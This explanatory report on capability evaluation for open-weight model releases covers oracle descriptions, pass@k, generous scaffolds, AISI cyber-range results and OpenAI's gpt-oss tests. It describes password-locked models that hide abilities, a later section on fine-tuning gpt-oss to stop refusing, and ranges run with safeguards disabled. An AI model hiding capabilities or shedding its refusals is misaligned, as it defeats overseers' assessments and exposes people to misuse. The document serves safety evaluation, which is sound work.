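On MMMU and MMMU-Pro, the conversation gave GPT-4o at least three quarters of the benefit of having the image. On MathVision it gave about half, and on MathVista GPT-4o did slightly better without the image. The describer was small, so a perfect description would presumably add more.

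DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o on three of the four tests without access to the images. An assessor who had used GPT-4o as the natively multimodal stand-in for DeepSeek-R1 would have underestimated its MathVision score by 12 points. The cause was reasoning, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 42.6 percent on that test from the questions alone, more than GPT-4o scored with the images. *MME-Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result on logic problems. Working only from GPT-4o's captions, DeepSeek-R1 and another text-only model, QwQ, both outscored Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can process images.

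A small describer is also a real retrofit, and it takes little training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on about 12,000 examples and left the stronger model unchanged.

In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) used human-written descriptions to get closer to a perfect description. They gave five multimodal models physics and geometry problems with the original image, the model's own description of it, or a human-written one. These are the results for three of the models.

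| Model and subject | Image | Own description | Human description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, physics | 44.0% | 55.9% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, geometry | 65.0% | 71.4% | 67.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, physics | 39.2% | 36.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, geometry | 39.4% | 35.0% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, physics | 26.2% | 25.5% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, geometry | 30.3% | 28.3% | 47.3% |

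The human description usually gave the highest score, often by a wide margin in geometry. But in four of the ten combinations of model and subject, the model did better with the image or with a description of its own, including one it wrote after seeing the question. Three of these differences are under two points and could be chance. The fourth is 4.4 points, for Gemini in geometry. Gemini was instructed to describe the governing principles as well as the picture, so it may have done some of the reasoning while writing the description. Even a careful human description may not be perfect, so an assessor should try several descriptions and use the highest score.

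### What a description leaves out

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, measured how much information is lost when a caption replaces an image. They wrote 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images and had a text-only model answer them from captions. Accuracy was 9 to 16 percentage points lower than with the images for strong commercial models, and 11 to 32 points lower for open ones. The gap exceeded 40 points for some open models on scenes a robot might have to act in. The models wrote their captions without knowing the questions, so a description aimed at the question should lose less.

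Image descriptions are most likely to lose fine distinctions and spatial detail, such as shape and layout. In *Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (2026), captions of cat and dog photographs generally preserved the species but often lost or misstated the breed. *RAVEN* (2026) gives the example of a captioner that might describe a picture of chicken thighs as "meat in a refrigerator", so that a later search for chicken thighs fails. Huang and colleagues discarded questions from their training data if GPT-4o could not solve them through conversation in up to eight attempts, typically because the picture was too complex or abstract to put into words.

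Written descriptions can't bound every capability that a trained vision adapter might add, because the adapter passes the image encoder's output straight to the language model and can carry detail that no caption mentions. For a labelled diagram or a table of results, a good description probably contains everything the model needs. A photograph of unhealthy cells is harder to describe, because the writer has to know which features matter, and an expert who knows may include the diagnosis in the description.

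An assessor can sort the questions beforehand with a filter from *See2Think* (2026). One model describes the image, with instructions not to answer the question or infer anything it can't see. Another model then tries the question five times from the description alone. If it succeeds at least three times, a description is enough for that question. If it succeeds less often, but a natively multimodal model can answer from the image, the question needs a different stand-in.

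Training on images may also help a model understand descriptions. In *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026), models answered questions about spatial layouts from text alone. Qwen3-VL-8B, which was trained on images, scored 42.1 percent, while the text-only Qwen3-8B scored 37.9 percent. In a larger pair of Qwen models, the one trained on images also scored higher, by about three points. A modifier who trains the language model itself on images could therefore gain a few points that the released model would not get from even a perfect description.

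### A perfect check of every answer

A model that tries a task many times may produce a right answer without being able to tell which attempt is right. It lacks a checker, and a perfect one would recognise a right answer whenever the model produced one. The assessor already has the answer key, so they can easily imitate a perfect checker by running the model $k$ times and counting the task as solved if any attempt is right.

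The resulting measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so for a single task

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a task 2 percent of the time has an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (its pass@100). For a set of tasks, the assessor has to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. If the model solves half the tasks 4 percent of the time and the other half never, its average success rate is still 2 percent, but its pass@100 is only 49 percent.

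The assessor doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate pass@k from a sample. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard formula. If $c$ of $n$ attempts are right, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain no right answer. With two right answers in 20 attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 45 percent.

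Pass@k is an upper bound on the accuracy of any method that chooses among the same $k$ attempts. A majority vote, a trained scoring model or a human expert can only select one of those attempts, so none of them can succeed unless at least one attempt is correct. This holds even if the attempts are not independent, although the formula with $p$ would then be wrong.

The bound fails if the model can learn something between attempts. Ten independent guesses at a number from 1 to 1,000 succeed about 1 percent of the time. If the model is told "higher" or "lower" after each guess, it can halve the range every time and always succeed within ten. An error message from a failed program can help a model in the same way. Training on the results of earlier attempts can also change the model's ability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* measures how much such training changes pass@256, which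 can rise or fall. The released model's pass@256 therefore doesn't guarantee anything about a version that somebody trains further.

Real methods of choosing among answers often do much worse than a perfect checker. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), majority voting and selection by a scoring model stopped improving at around 100 attempts, while the share of problems with at least one right answer kept rising to over 95 percent. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that a vote succeeds only if the right answer is the most common one, whereas pass@k counts a problem as solved if the right answer appears at least once. It adds that few fields have a reliable automatic check. The exceptions include code with a test suite and mathematical proofs that a computer can verify.

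Even a good checker makes a difference if it sometimes accepts wrong answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a checker that accepts a right answer with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. If the system submits one of the accepted attempts at random, that attempt is right with probability

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}.$$

If the model that succeeds on 2 percent of attempts has a checker that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 1 percent of wrong ones, the system can succeed at most 65 percent of the time, however many attempts it makes. After 100 attempts it succeeds 61 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent with a perfect checker.

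How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked, so pass@k may be close to what they could achieve, provided $k$ is at least the number of attempts they can make. Checking one answer for a laboratory protocol could take weeks of experiments, so pass@100 would greatly overstate the danger.

### How a real tool can beat the perfect one

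A tool can do some of the reasoning for the model. The right document supplies facts and leaves the reasoning to the released model, but a modifier could instead connect the model to a stronger one that returns a complete solution. The open-book score doesn't bound what that combined system can do. The assessor would have to test the stronger model too, although the released model may then contribute little to the danger. O'Brien and colleagues similarly point out that people can often use a search tool themselves and so may gain little from the model.

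Sometimes the hard part of finding documents is knowing what to search for. When *BrowseComp-Plus* entered each full question into the best search engine it tested, the top five results contained only 14.5 percent of the documents with evidence. GPT-5 found 79 percent with the same engine by making about 22 searches per question. An assessor who supplies the documents does all this work for the model, which usually makes the upper bound loose.

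Supplying the documents can also make the bound false, because the assessor has to know which ones are right. Fourteen annotators spent over 400 hours verifying the evidence for *BrowseComp-Plus*. They confirmed only 830 of 1,005 questions, mostly because they couldn't find enough evidence for the rest, even though the answers were known. For an open-ended plan that nobody has written down, the assessor might pick worse documents than a good search tool would find.

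One remedy is to supply some of the evidence and let the model search for the rest. In *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026), some models in this position answered too early, while others searched a great deal but did not find or combine what they needed. A modifier might be able to train away either failure, so the assessor should not treat them as permanent.

A model can also query a real tool repeatedly, while an oracle test often supplies the tool's output only once. When Huang and colleagues allowed only one exchange about each image, scores fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points. The loss would probably be larger in long research tasks, where each query depends on earlier results. The assessor can reduce this loss by having a person, or a strong vision model, answer the released model's follow-up queries.

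Finally, the model may use perfect output badly. Qwen3-32B failed 50 of the 830 questions in *BrowseComp-Plus* because the right documents did not fit in its context window. A search tool that returned short extracts would have avoided this. *DeepResearch-Slice* (2026) criticises the common assumption that a model with the right document will reach the right answer. An assessor can shorten the documents, extend the context window, or fine-tune the model on examples of good document use. They should also run the best existing tool alongside the perfect one. If the model answers a question only with the existing tool, the supposedly perfect output was not good enough.

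### When the bound is too loose

The models that did well on the open-book biology test had 6.9 billion parameters and far less training than most open models of their size. Almost any current open model would probably do at least as well. An assessor who withheld models because of high open-book scores would block nearly every release, whether or not the model was safe.

Pass@k has the same problem on multiple-choice tests, because a perfect check is informative only when a right answer is hard to get by luck. With four options, a model that guesses at random has a 94 percent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

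Qwen3-32B scores 10 percent on the research questions with existing search and 83 percent with perfect documents. If the danger threshold lies between those scores, the score with perfect documents does little to establish whether better search could take the model past it. A tighter test would supply the documents that a search within the stated budget could find, including irrelevant ones.

An oracle test is most useful when the model still fails. Jaiswal and colleagues gave each model a human description for the physics problems it had got wrong from the image. Gemini 2.5 Flash then solved 61 percent and Llama 4 Maverick only 7 percent. A better describer would therefore do little for Llama 4 Maverick on such problems, and an assessor could concentrate on retrofits that might improve its reasoning.

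## Generous scaffolds and help from experts

Nobody knows what a perfect scaffold would look like. An assessor can replace a search engine by finding the right document by hand, but a scaffold affects every step of a task, and no answer key exists for that. Expert advice has the same problem. The assessor can only give the released model far more help than modifiers are likely to give it, then check whether the extra help raises the score, because it often doesn't.

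### What makes a scaffold generous

Besides adding attempts, tools and helper models, an assessor can give the model more time and tokens, or make the test easier, for instance by starting a hacking exercise with the model already inside the network.

Extra tokens have a fairly predictable effect. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range required 32 steps to take over a company's network. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase brought a similar improvement, and AISI saw no plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent and required no particular skill from the operator.

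If scores keep rising with more tokens, a test with a fixed number of tokens is weak evidence of what an attacker who can afford more could do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a typical successful run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that rate, 100 million tokens cost about $230 and a billion about $2,300, which many hobbyists could pay. The assessor therefore has to run the test with more tokens than the stated budget would buy, or measure scores at several token counts and extrapolate.

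Extra attempts also help in a predictable way, as pass@k shows. The design of the scaffold is much harder to get right.

### Scaffolds built by stronger models

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones. They used four tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what the characters in a story know, believe and want. A typical question might be where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were out of the room.

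The strong model, called the builder, received instructions, sample code for calling the weaker model, and 195 questions with answers. It wrote a scaffold, ran it on those questions, studied the mistakes and revised the code. It ran about five tests on average. The scaffold could include anything from a better prompt to a program that answered some questions without calling the weaker model. Qian and colleagues then ran the finished scaffold on a hidden set of 3,900 questions.

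Five builders wrote scaffolds for both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash, three times each. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly, averaged over the builders.

| Test | GPT-5.4-mini alone | GPT-5.4-mini with scaffold | Gemini-3.5-flash alone | Gemini-3.5-flash with scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Hi-ToM | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
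| MMToM-QA | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| MuMA-ToM | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.488 | 0.750 | 0.761 | 0.871 |

Every builder raised the average score of both models. But the scaffold lowered Gemini-3.5-flash's score in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and test, mostly where the model had already done well, and almost all of the model's gain came from BigToM. GPT-5.4-mini had more mistakes to correct, and none of its 20 combinations got worse.

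Qian and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4-mini with 57 scaffolds from a larger set of builders. The choice of builder made a large difference, with scaffolds by GPT-5.5 averaging 0.875 and those by Grok-0.1 averaging 0.563. More reasoning by the builder also helped. The average for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 0.711 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.856 at its highest. GPT-5.4-mini could also write a useful scaffold for itself, though the gain was smaller.

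Elaborate scaffolds were not reliably better. Code length was only weakly related to score. The seven scaffolds that made the model check its answers averaged 0.679, compared with 0.775 for the other 50. This is only a correlation, and weaker builders may have been more likely to add checks, but it is a reason not to assume that extra review can only help.

These tests measure reasoning about short stories, and the gains might be quite different on a dangerous task. The lesson that results depend on the choice of builder is more likely to apply there. With a poor builder, an assessor would have greatly underestimated how capable GPT-5.4-mini could become.

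### Interventions that help only one model

In *AgentFloor*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) studied smaller changes. They tested GPT-5 and 16 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters on 30 tasks that required following instructions and using simple tools. The hardest tasks took 8 to 12 tool calls and imposed conditions that the model had to satisfy throughout. GPT-5 passed 10 percent of its runs on these tasks and the best open model passed 16 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then tried four interventions.

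One was a sentence in the prompt telling the model that it had to call the tool that submits its decision. On one purchasing task, this raised Ministral-3 8B's successes from zero to five in five attempts. The model had already been finding the right answer but writing it as ordinary text instead of submitting it. The same sentence had no effect on the four other models tested, which all failed before they had anything to submit.

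Doubling the number of steps raised GPT-5's success rate on that same task from one in nine to four in nine, but made almost no difference elsewhere because GPT-5 usually failed by giving up early. The open model with the best overall score, Gemma 4 26B, matched GPT-5 at about 60 percent but had different weaknesses. On the hardest tasks, it ran out of steps in 41 percent of its attempts and called tools that did not exist in another 36 percent.

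Turning off Qwen3's reasoning mode raised the 32-billion-parameter version's score by 12 percentage points on tasks that chain two tools together, but lowered the scores of the 8-billion and 14-billion versions by 9 and 12 points. An assessor who tuned a scaffold on the 32-billion version would have chosen the wrong reasoning setting for the two smaller ones, and vice versa.

In the last intervention, Karmakar and Chatterjee told the model to plan first, then carry out the plan, then submit. They expected this advice, which a sensible expert might give, to stop models from giving up early. It lowered the scores of all four models they tried, by 5 points for Gemma 4 26B, 6 for Qwen3 32B, 14 for Nemotron-3-Nano 4B and 33 for Ministral-3 8B. Ministral followed the instruction not to call tools while planning, wrote a careful plan, and then gave its final answer without calling a tool.

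Each task had few runs, so the figures are rough. But the transcripts show why the effects differ, which makes the pattern more convincing. An easy first step for an assessor would be to read transcripts to see where the released model fails before deciding how to help it.

### Taking the best of many scaffolds

One elaborate scaffold is therefore not an upper bound. An assessor should try many and keep the highest score, including the score with no scaffold at all:

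$$U = \max\{S(0), S(s_1), \ldots, S(s_n)\}.$$

Including $S(0)$ keeps scaffolds that hurt performance from lowering the result, since modifiers can always leave them out. But $U$ is only the largest of several lower bounds. A modifier with the same tools and skill as the assessor may build a better scaffold, $s_{n+1}$.

An automated search through dozens of scaffolds can still miss a better design that has already been published. With GPT-5.4-mini, the best of the 57 automatically built scaffolds scored 0.912, while a scaffold that people had designed for this kind of reasoning scored 0.939. The assessor should therefore test published designs too.

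Using several different builders is more useful than having one builder repeat the work. When the same builder worked under the same conditions several times, the standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.036. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of three scaffolds from one builder will beat a typical one by about 0.03 on average. The gap between the best and worst builders was much larger, at 0.31.

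The assessor should also choose the scaffold on different tasks from those that produce the final score. Suppose the assessor tries 20 scaffolds on 30 tasks each, and all of them have a true success rate of 50 percent. The best will score about 67 percent by luck. This error raises the bound, so it does not cause false reassurance by itself, but the assessor could mistake the extra 17 points for a safety margin. Selecting on separate tasks keeps this error out of the final score. Qian and colleagues found that 195 questions were enough for selection, as scores on them predicted the final scores closely and were only 0.021 too high on average.

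For a looser bound, the assessor can count a task as solved if any of the scaffolds solves it. This covers a modifier who picks the best scaffold for each task. Together, the top scaffolds corrected 97 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's original mistakes, which would put the combined score above 98 percent. But like pass@k, this count means little when answers are easy to guess, and two of these four tests offer only two answers per question.

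The best score is a plausible upper bound only if the assessor has some advantage over the modifiers, such as a stronger builder, many more tokens or an easier test. A builder that is not yet public gives an advantage only until other people can use an equally good model. After that, anyone can use such a model to write scaffolds for an older open model without changing the older model's weights.

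### A hacking test under easy conditions

In December 2026 the British institute published results from Zero Energy, a range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest range so far. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted weak path for the model to find. The model started on a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but it had no network account and received no hints. Its goal was to recover the hash, a scrambled form, of the administrator's password for the research part of the network.

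Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These models are closed, but the test is a good example of what an assessor can conclude from generous conditions.

Several conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no staff watching for intrusions or responding to attacks. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also let the model pose as a machine inside the network, so it could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

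If a model cannot pass a test that is easier than the real task in every way that matters, it cannot do the real task either. Passing the test proves much less, because a model that succeeds when nobody is watching might fail against a security team that notices it after an hour. So GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is reassuring, but the Astra models' success does not prove that they could break into a well-staffed company.

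GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is only partly reassuring, because Zero Energy was not easier in every way. AISI built it to follow good security practice, while many real companies have old, neglected systems and employees whom an attacker can trick, so the failure is little evidence of how Sol would do against them. Sol also worked alone, and according to Zorz, AISI points out that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could have improved the results.

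Testing only a few times would weaken the reassurance further, because even 12 failures in a row are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate of up to 22 percent.

Once models pass an easy test, the assessor can make it more realistic one condition at a time and see when they start to fail. Active defenders are the obvious first addition. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including them because models may soon pass nearly all tests against passive targets. But the same study gives a reason to keep giving models a head start, because one model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made in breaking into a system. Real attackers may also start partway through, so a test that always starts the model outside the system could be too hard to serve as an upper bound.

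Reassuring test failures can go out of date within months. On the 32-step range, the best single run by any model released up to February 2026 completed 22 steps. AISI reported that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reported that a newer version finished in 6 of 10. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay unsolved for much longer, but the Astra models solved it the first time the institute tested them on it.

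These advances came from new models, so they do not show how far a better scaffold could have taken GPT-5.6 Sol, but they are still relevant to a decision about open weights. An assessor who judged open models by the strongest closed model's failure would soon have had to revise that judgement, especially as AISI found that open-weight models had narrowed their lag behind leading models since 2025. AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's jump.

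### Four kinds of expert help

An expert can give the model a hint, such as which part of a program to examine, or divide the task into subtasks for the model to do one at a time. They can also write examples for fine-tuning, or work with the model during the task, choosing among its suggestions and correcting its mistakes.

Two methods from 2024 made expert help measurable. Cybench, a collection of hacking competition exercises, broke exercises into guided subtasks. Google DeepMind measured how much information an expert had to supply before an agent could finish a task. Models at the time failed most long tasks, and a score of zero didn't show whether a model needed one hint or fifty.

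Subtasks can give a true upper bound under one condition. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model completes step $i$ when all the earlier steps are right. The chance of completing all $m$ steps is

$$P = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m \le \min_i p_i.$$

Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model succeeds 90 percent of the time on each of nine steps and 5 percent of the time on the other. It completes the whole task about 2 percent of the time. A modifier who perfected the nine easier steps could raise this to 5 percent at most. Exceeding 5 percent would require improving the hard step, so the assessor can focus on that step.

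The condition is that every successful route goes through the hard step. This may hold in a school-style exercise with one intended solution, but it could not hold in Zero Energy, because nobody had laid out a route and the models found their own. An expert who divides such a task into steps describes one way of doing it, so a model that fails at a step might still complete the task another way.

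The amount of help can be expressed in bits. An expert who picks the best of four suggestions supplies $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and if they do this six times they supply 12. Without the expert, a novice might have to try all $4^6 = 4{,}096$ combinations. But if the novice can tell immediately when a choice is wrong, they need at most $6 \times 4 = 24$ tries. The same 12 bits could therefore be easy to replace in hacking, where an attempt often fails visibly within seconds, but nearly impossible to replace in laboratory work, where each try may take weeks.

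Strong models need fewer hints than the models of 2024 did, and the Astra models needed none on Zero Energy. Strong models can now also do part of the expert's job, as the builders did in Qian and colleagues' experiment. This makes good help cheaper and available to more people. A test that used experts to exceed what a novice could manage may therefore have a smaller margin than it seems to, because the novice can ask a newer model for the same advice.

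### Whether the score belongs to the model or the helper

Some help is so complete that the score doesn't measure the model's own capability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating French words. If a prompt asks a model to translate as a professional translator would, a good answer shows that the model knows French, but if the prompt includes a French–English dictionary, the answer might show only that the model can look words up.

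In one scaffold from the theory-of-mind experiment, code written by the builder, Claude Opus 4.7, answered practically every question without GPT-5.4-mini. That scaffold scored 0.879, and scaffolds tended to score higher when code answered a larger share of the questions. Qian and colleagues suggest that scaffolds mainly bring out ability that the weaker model already has but does not use reliably. That may be true of the questions the model still answered itself, but the ability to answer the rest came from the builder.

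An assessor can check how much of a score comes from the help by giving the same help to a much weaker model. If the weaker model scores nearly as well, the help accounts for most of the score. A much lower score means the released model contributes something that the help cannot replace.

The score can be a valid upper bound in either case, as long as modifiers could not get better help. But if an old, widely available model scores almost as high with the same hints, withholding the new one would do little to protect against people who have those hints.

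Human help is also difficult to standardise. One expert may rescue a failing attempt that another would abandon, and an expert who knows the subject may not know how to work with the model. The planning prompt that lowered four models' scores is a mild example of this. An assessor can reduce the problem by using several experts, recording everything they tell the model, and reporting their qualifications and how long they spent alongside the score. There is less evidence on people working beside the model than on scaffolds, and AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

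### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Assessors usually cannot tell how much ability their methods have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding an ability in a model deliberately, so that they knew what a complete recovery would look like. They called the result a password-locked model, and made it as follows:

1. They fine-tuned a capable model to do a task well. For programming this was a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek.
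2. They trained a much weaker model, Pythia-1B, to attempt the same task, which it did badly.
3. They trained a copy of the capable model to give the strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the weak model otherwise.
4. They tried to recover the strong performance without using the password, and measured it on problems they had kept aside.

If the locked model scores $S_{\text{pw}}$ with the password and $S_{\text{rec}}$ after the attempted recovery, the recovery has missed

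$$e = S_{\text{pw}} - S_{\text{rec}}.$$

This is the shortfall that a stand-in's lead over the best retrofit has to cover.

The main experiments covered programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The programming set had 3,837 problems and the mathematics set had 12,500. In the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from.

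Training on one recognisable type of problem also unlocked the ability to solve other types. It could even unlock abilities that the researchers had hidden behind a different password. An assessor may therefore be able to recover a hidden dangerous ability by training the model on examples of a harmless ability that is also hidden.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models scored higher than Llama but lower than they did with the password. On the task of explaining code errors, even training on correct reference answers left a large gap. The capable model had learned that task by reinforcement learning, and imitating answers from another source did not restore its full skill. Training on the capable model's own answers closed the gap almost completely, but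 a real assessor would not have those answers.

The best specialist may not write the best training data, because the examples have to be both correct and within the model's ability to imitate. If good examples are unavailable but the assessor can recognise a good answer, the assessor can use reinforcement learning instead. It also often recovered most of the hidden ability, as long as the examples it started from were not too poor.

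A password lock added by fine-tuning might be easier to overcome than a weakness that arose naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues partly addressed this by testing small models locked during their original training, and found broadly similar results. The experiments still used models of about 7 billion parameters, and a model that hid an ability on purpose might behave differently from one trained to follow a password.

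An assessor could use the method to test their own red team. They could lock a known, harmless ability in the stand-in behind a password, give the team the stand-in without the password, and see how much of the ability the team recovers.

### Hidden abilities and missing ones

Success on a locked model shows that the team can find capabilities the model already has, but many retrofits supply something it lacks. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of fine-tuning cannot be used to estimate the gains from tools, scaffolds, or very large training runs that teach a model new skills.

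The amount of training needed helps show whether a model is learning a new ability or already had it. One programming example contains far too little information to teach a model to program, so if it produces a large and general improvement, the ability must have been there already. The sentence that rescued Ministral-3 8B worked for the same reason. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained did not fully catch up even after long fine-tuning on biology papers, because they had much less existing ability for the extra training to uncover.

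Hidden and missing abilities can be hard to tell apart in practice. Greenblatt and colleagues note that when fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training, it is not always clear whether it has revealed an ability or taught it again. The difference may matter little to someone attacking an open model, who gets the ability either way, but it matters to the assessor. Finding a hidden ability takes only a few good examples and some patience, while adding a missing one takes a component or a large amount of data from outside.

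## A release decision that used stand-ins: OpenAI's gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to uncover abilities the model already had and to add ones it lacked. They call this malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model to stop refusing, then trained separate versions to research biology on the web and to solve hacking challenges. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in July that the company needed to run more safety tests before the release.

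OpenAI wanted to know whether attackers could bring gpt-oss up to "High" capability, a level defined in its risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices enough help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions fell short of that level. OpenAI also decided that the release would not significantly advance open models' biological capabilities, and it released the weights.

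The policy covers a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for this but did not fine-tune it for this, because the model was far below the threshold and had already been trained extensively on software tasks.

### The attacker and the training

The assumed attacker was skilled and had a seven-figure computing budget, but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's own team had more to work with, including unpublished data and the reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its commercial reasoning models. OpenAI meant this red team to be stronger than the attackers it stood in for.

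Wallace and colleagues rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests to remove its refusals. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's score on a general science test did not drop much.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to alternate between reasoning and searching the web. The data included public sets of biology and chemistry questions, private sets, and browsing tasks from the training of Deep Research, OpenAI's research tool. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The team therefore used o3, a stronger closed OpenAI model, to insert errors into published procedures, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

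The hacking data consisted of 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant exploits a deliberately flawed program or file to recover hidden text. The model had a command line, standard hacking tools and a web browser. OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions and set aside the professional-level challenges for the final test.

### Biology results

The table compares the biology version with human experts and with a version of o3 that does not refuse. The expert figures come from OpenAI's model card and from Wallace and colleagues.

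| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | about 20% | above | below |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | between the two | one point above |
| Errors in published procedures | 42% (median) | below | below |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below | below |

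The one-point lead over o3 is small enough to be due to chance. In the model card, which reports results for the final version of gpt-oss instead of a slightly earlier one, o3 came first on that test too.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 (then a leading open model) with web browsing. SecureBio also tried the models by hand and found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

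Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored close to its open rivals on most tests. It was level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on published procedures, and within the margin of error of Kimi K2, DeepSeek and Qwen3 Thinking on the long-form questions. On the unpublished procedures, however, gpt-oss beat all three by a statistically significant margin, even without the extra training.

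Wallace and colleagues also had the model answer each question several times and took the most common answer, but this did not improve the results. The model's limit could still be higher, because voting often does much worse than a perfect checker would. But voting may fairly approximate what a novice could do in biology, because a novice has no quick way to check which answer is right.

OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in the original training of gpt-oss, and an attacker might put that material back. To see how much this could matter, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After the same training to stop them from refusing requests, the two models did about equally well on biology.

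Restoring the data would therefore probably not improve the model quickly. The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody trained gpt-oss on the missing documents, and Wallace and colleagues say further pre-training might still raise its scores.

### Hacking results

Fine-tuning improved hacking much less. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In the model card, the version fine-tuned for hacking came within three percentage points of o3.

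Most of the gain in biology had come from removing refusals and adding web search, but neither helped on the hacking tasks. The original model never refused them, and it rarely used the browser. Even after training, it did not try to browse in 74 percent of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent. If both figures are shares of all attempts, browsing helped in about 15 percent of those in which the model tried it. The 4 percent figure therefore partly reflects how rarely the model searched, which a modifier might change with different training. An oracle test, with the relevant technical documents already in the prompt, would have measured how much the information helped regardless of how often the model searched.

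Most of the failures were general ones, such as misjudging how long commands would take, making mistakes in calling tools, ignoring hints, and abandoning promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues think this is why training on hacking did not help, since gpt-oss had already had a great deal of general training as an agent. But small changes to a scaffold can sometimes fix such failures, as one added sentence in the prompt did for Ministral-3 8B.

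OpenAI did try other methods, such as training gpt-oss on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3 and having the model propose several commands at each step and choose the best. None added more than four points.

The team then estimated what persistence alone could achieve. It fitted this curve to the share of professional challenges solved at least once in $k$ attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right).$$

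Here $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and $\alpha$ adjusts for similarity between attempts. If $\alpha = 1$, the attempts are independent. If $\alpha = 0.5$, an attacker needs four times as many attempts to get the benefit of twice as many independent ones. On the fitted curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75 percent of the challenges.

Wallace and colleagues call this a naive estimate. The formula assumes that enough attempts will solve every challenge, so 367 is too low if the model can't solve some of them. Their reading of the number is still sensible, because an attacker who uses their own computers to search public code for flaws can make hundreds of attempts unnoticed, while someone breaking into a live network probably can't.

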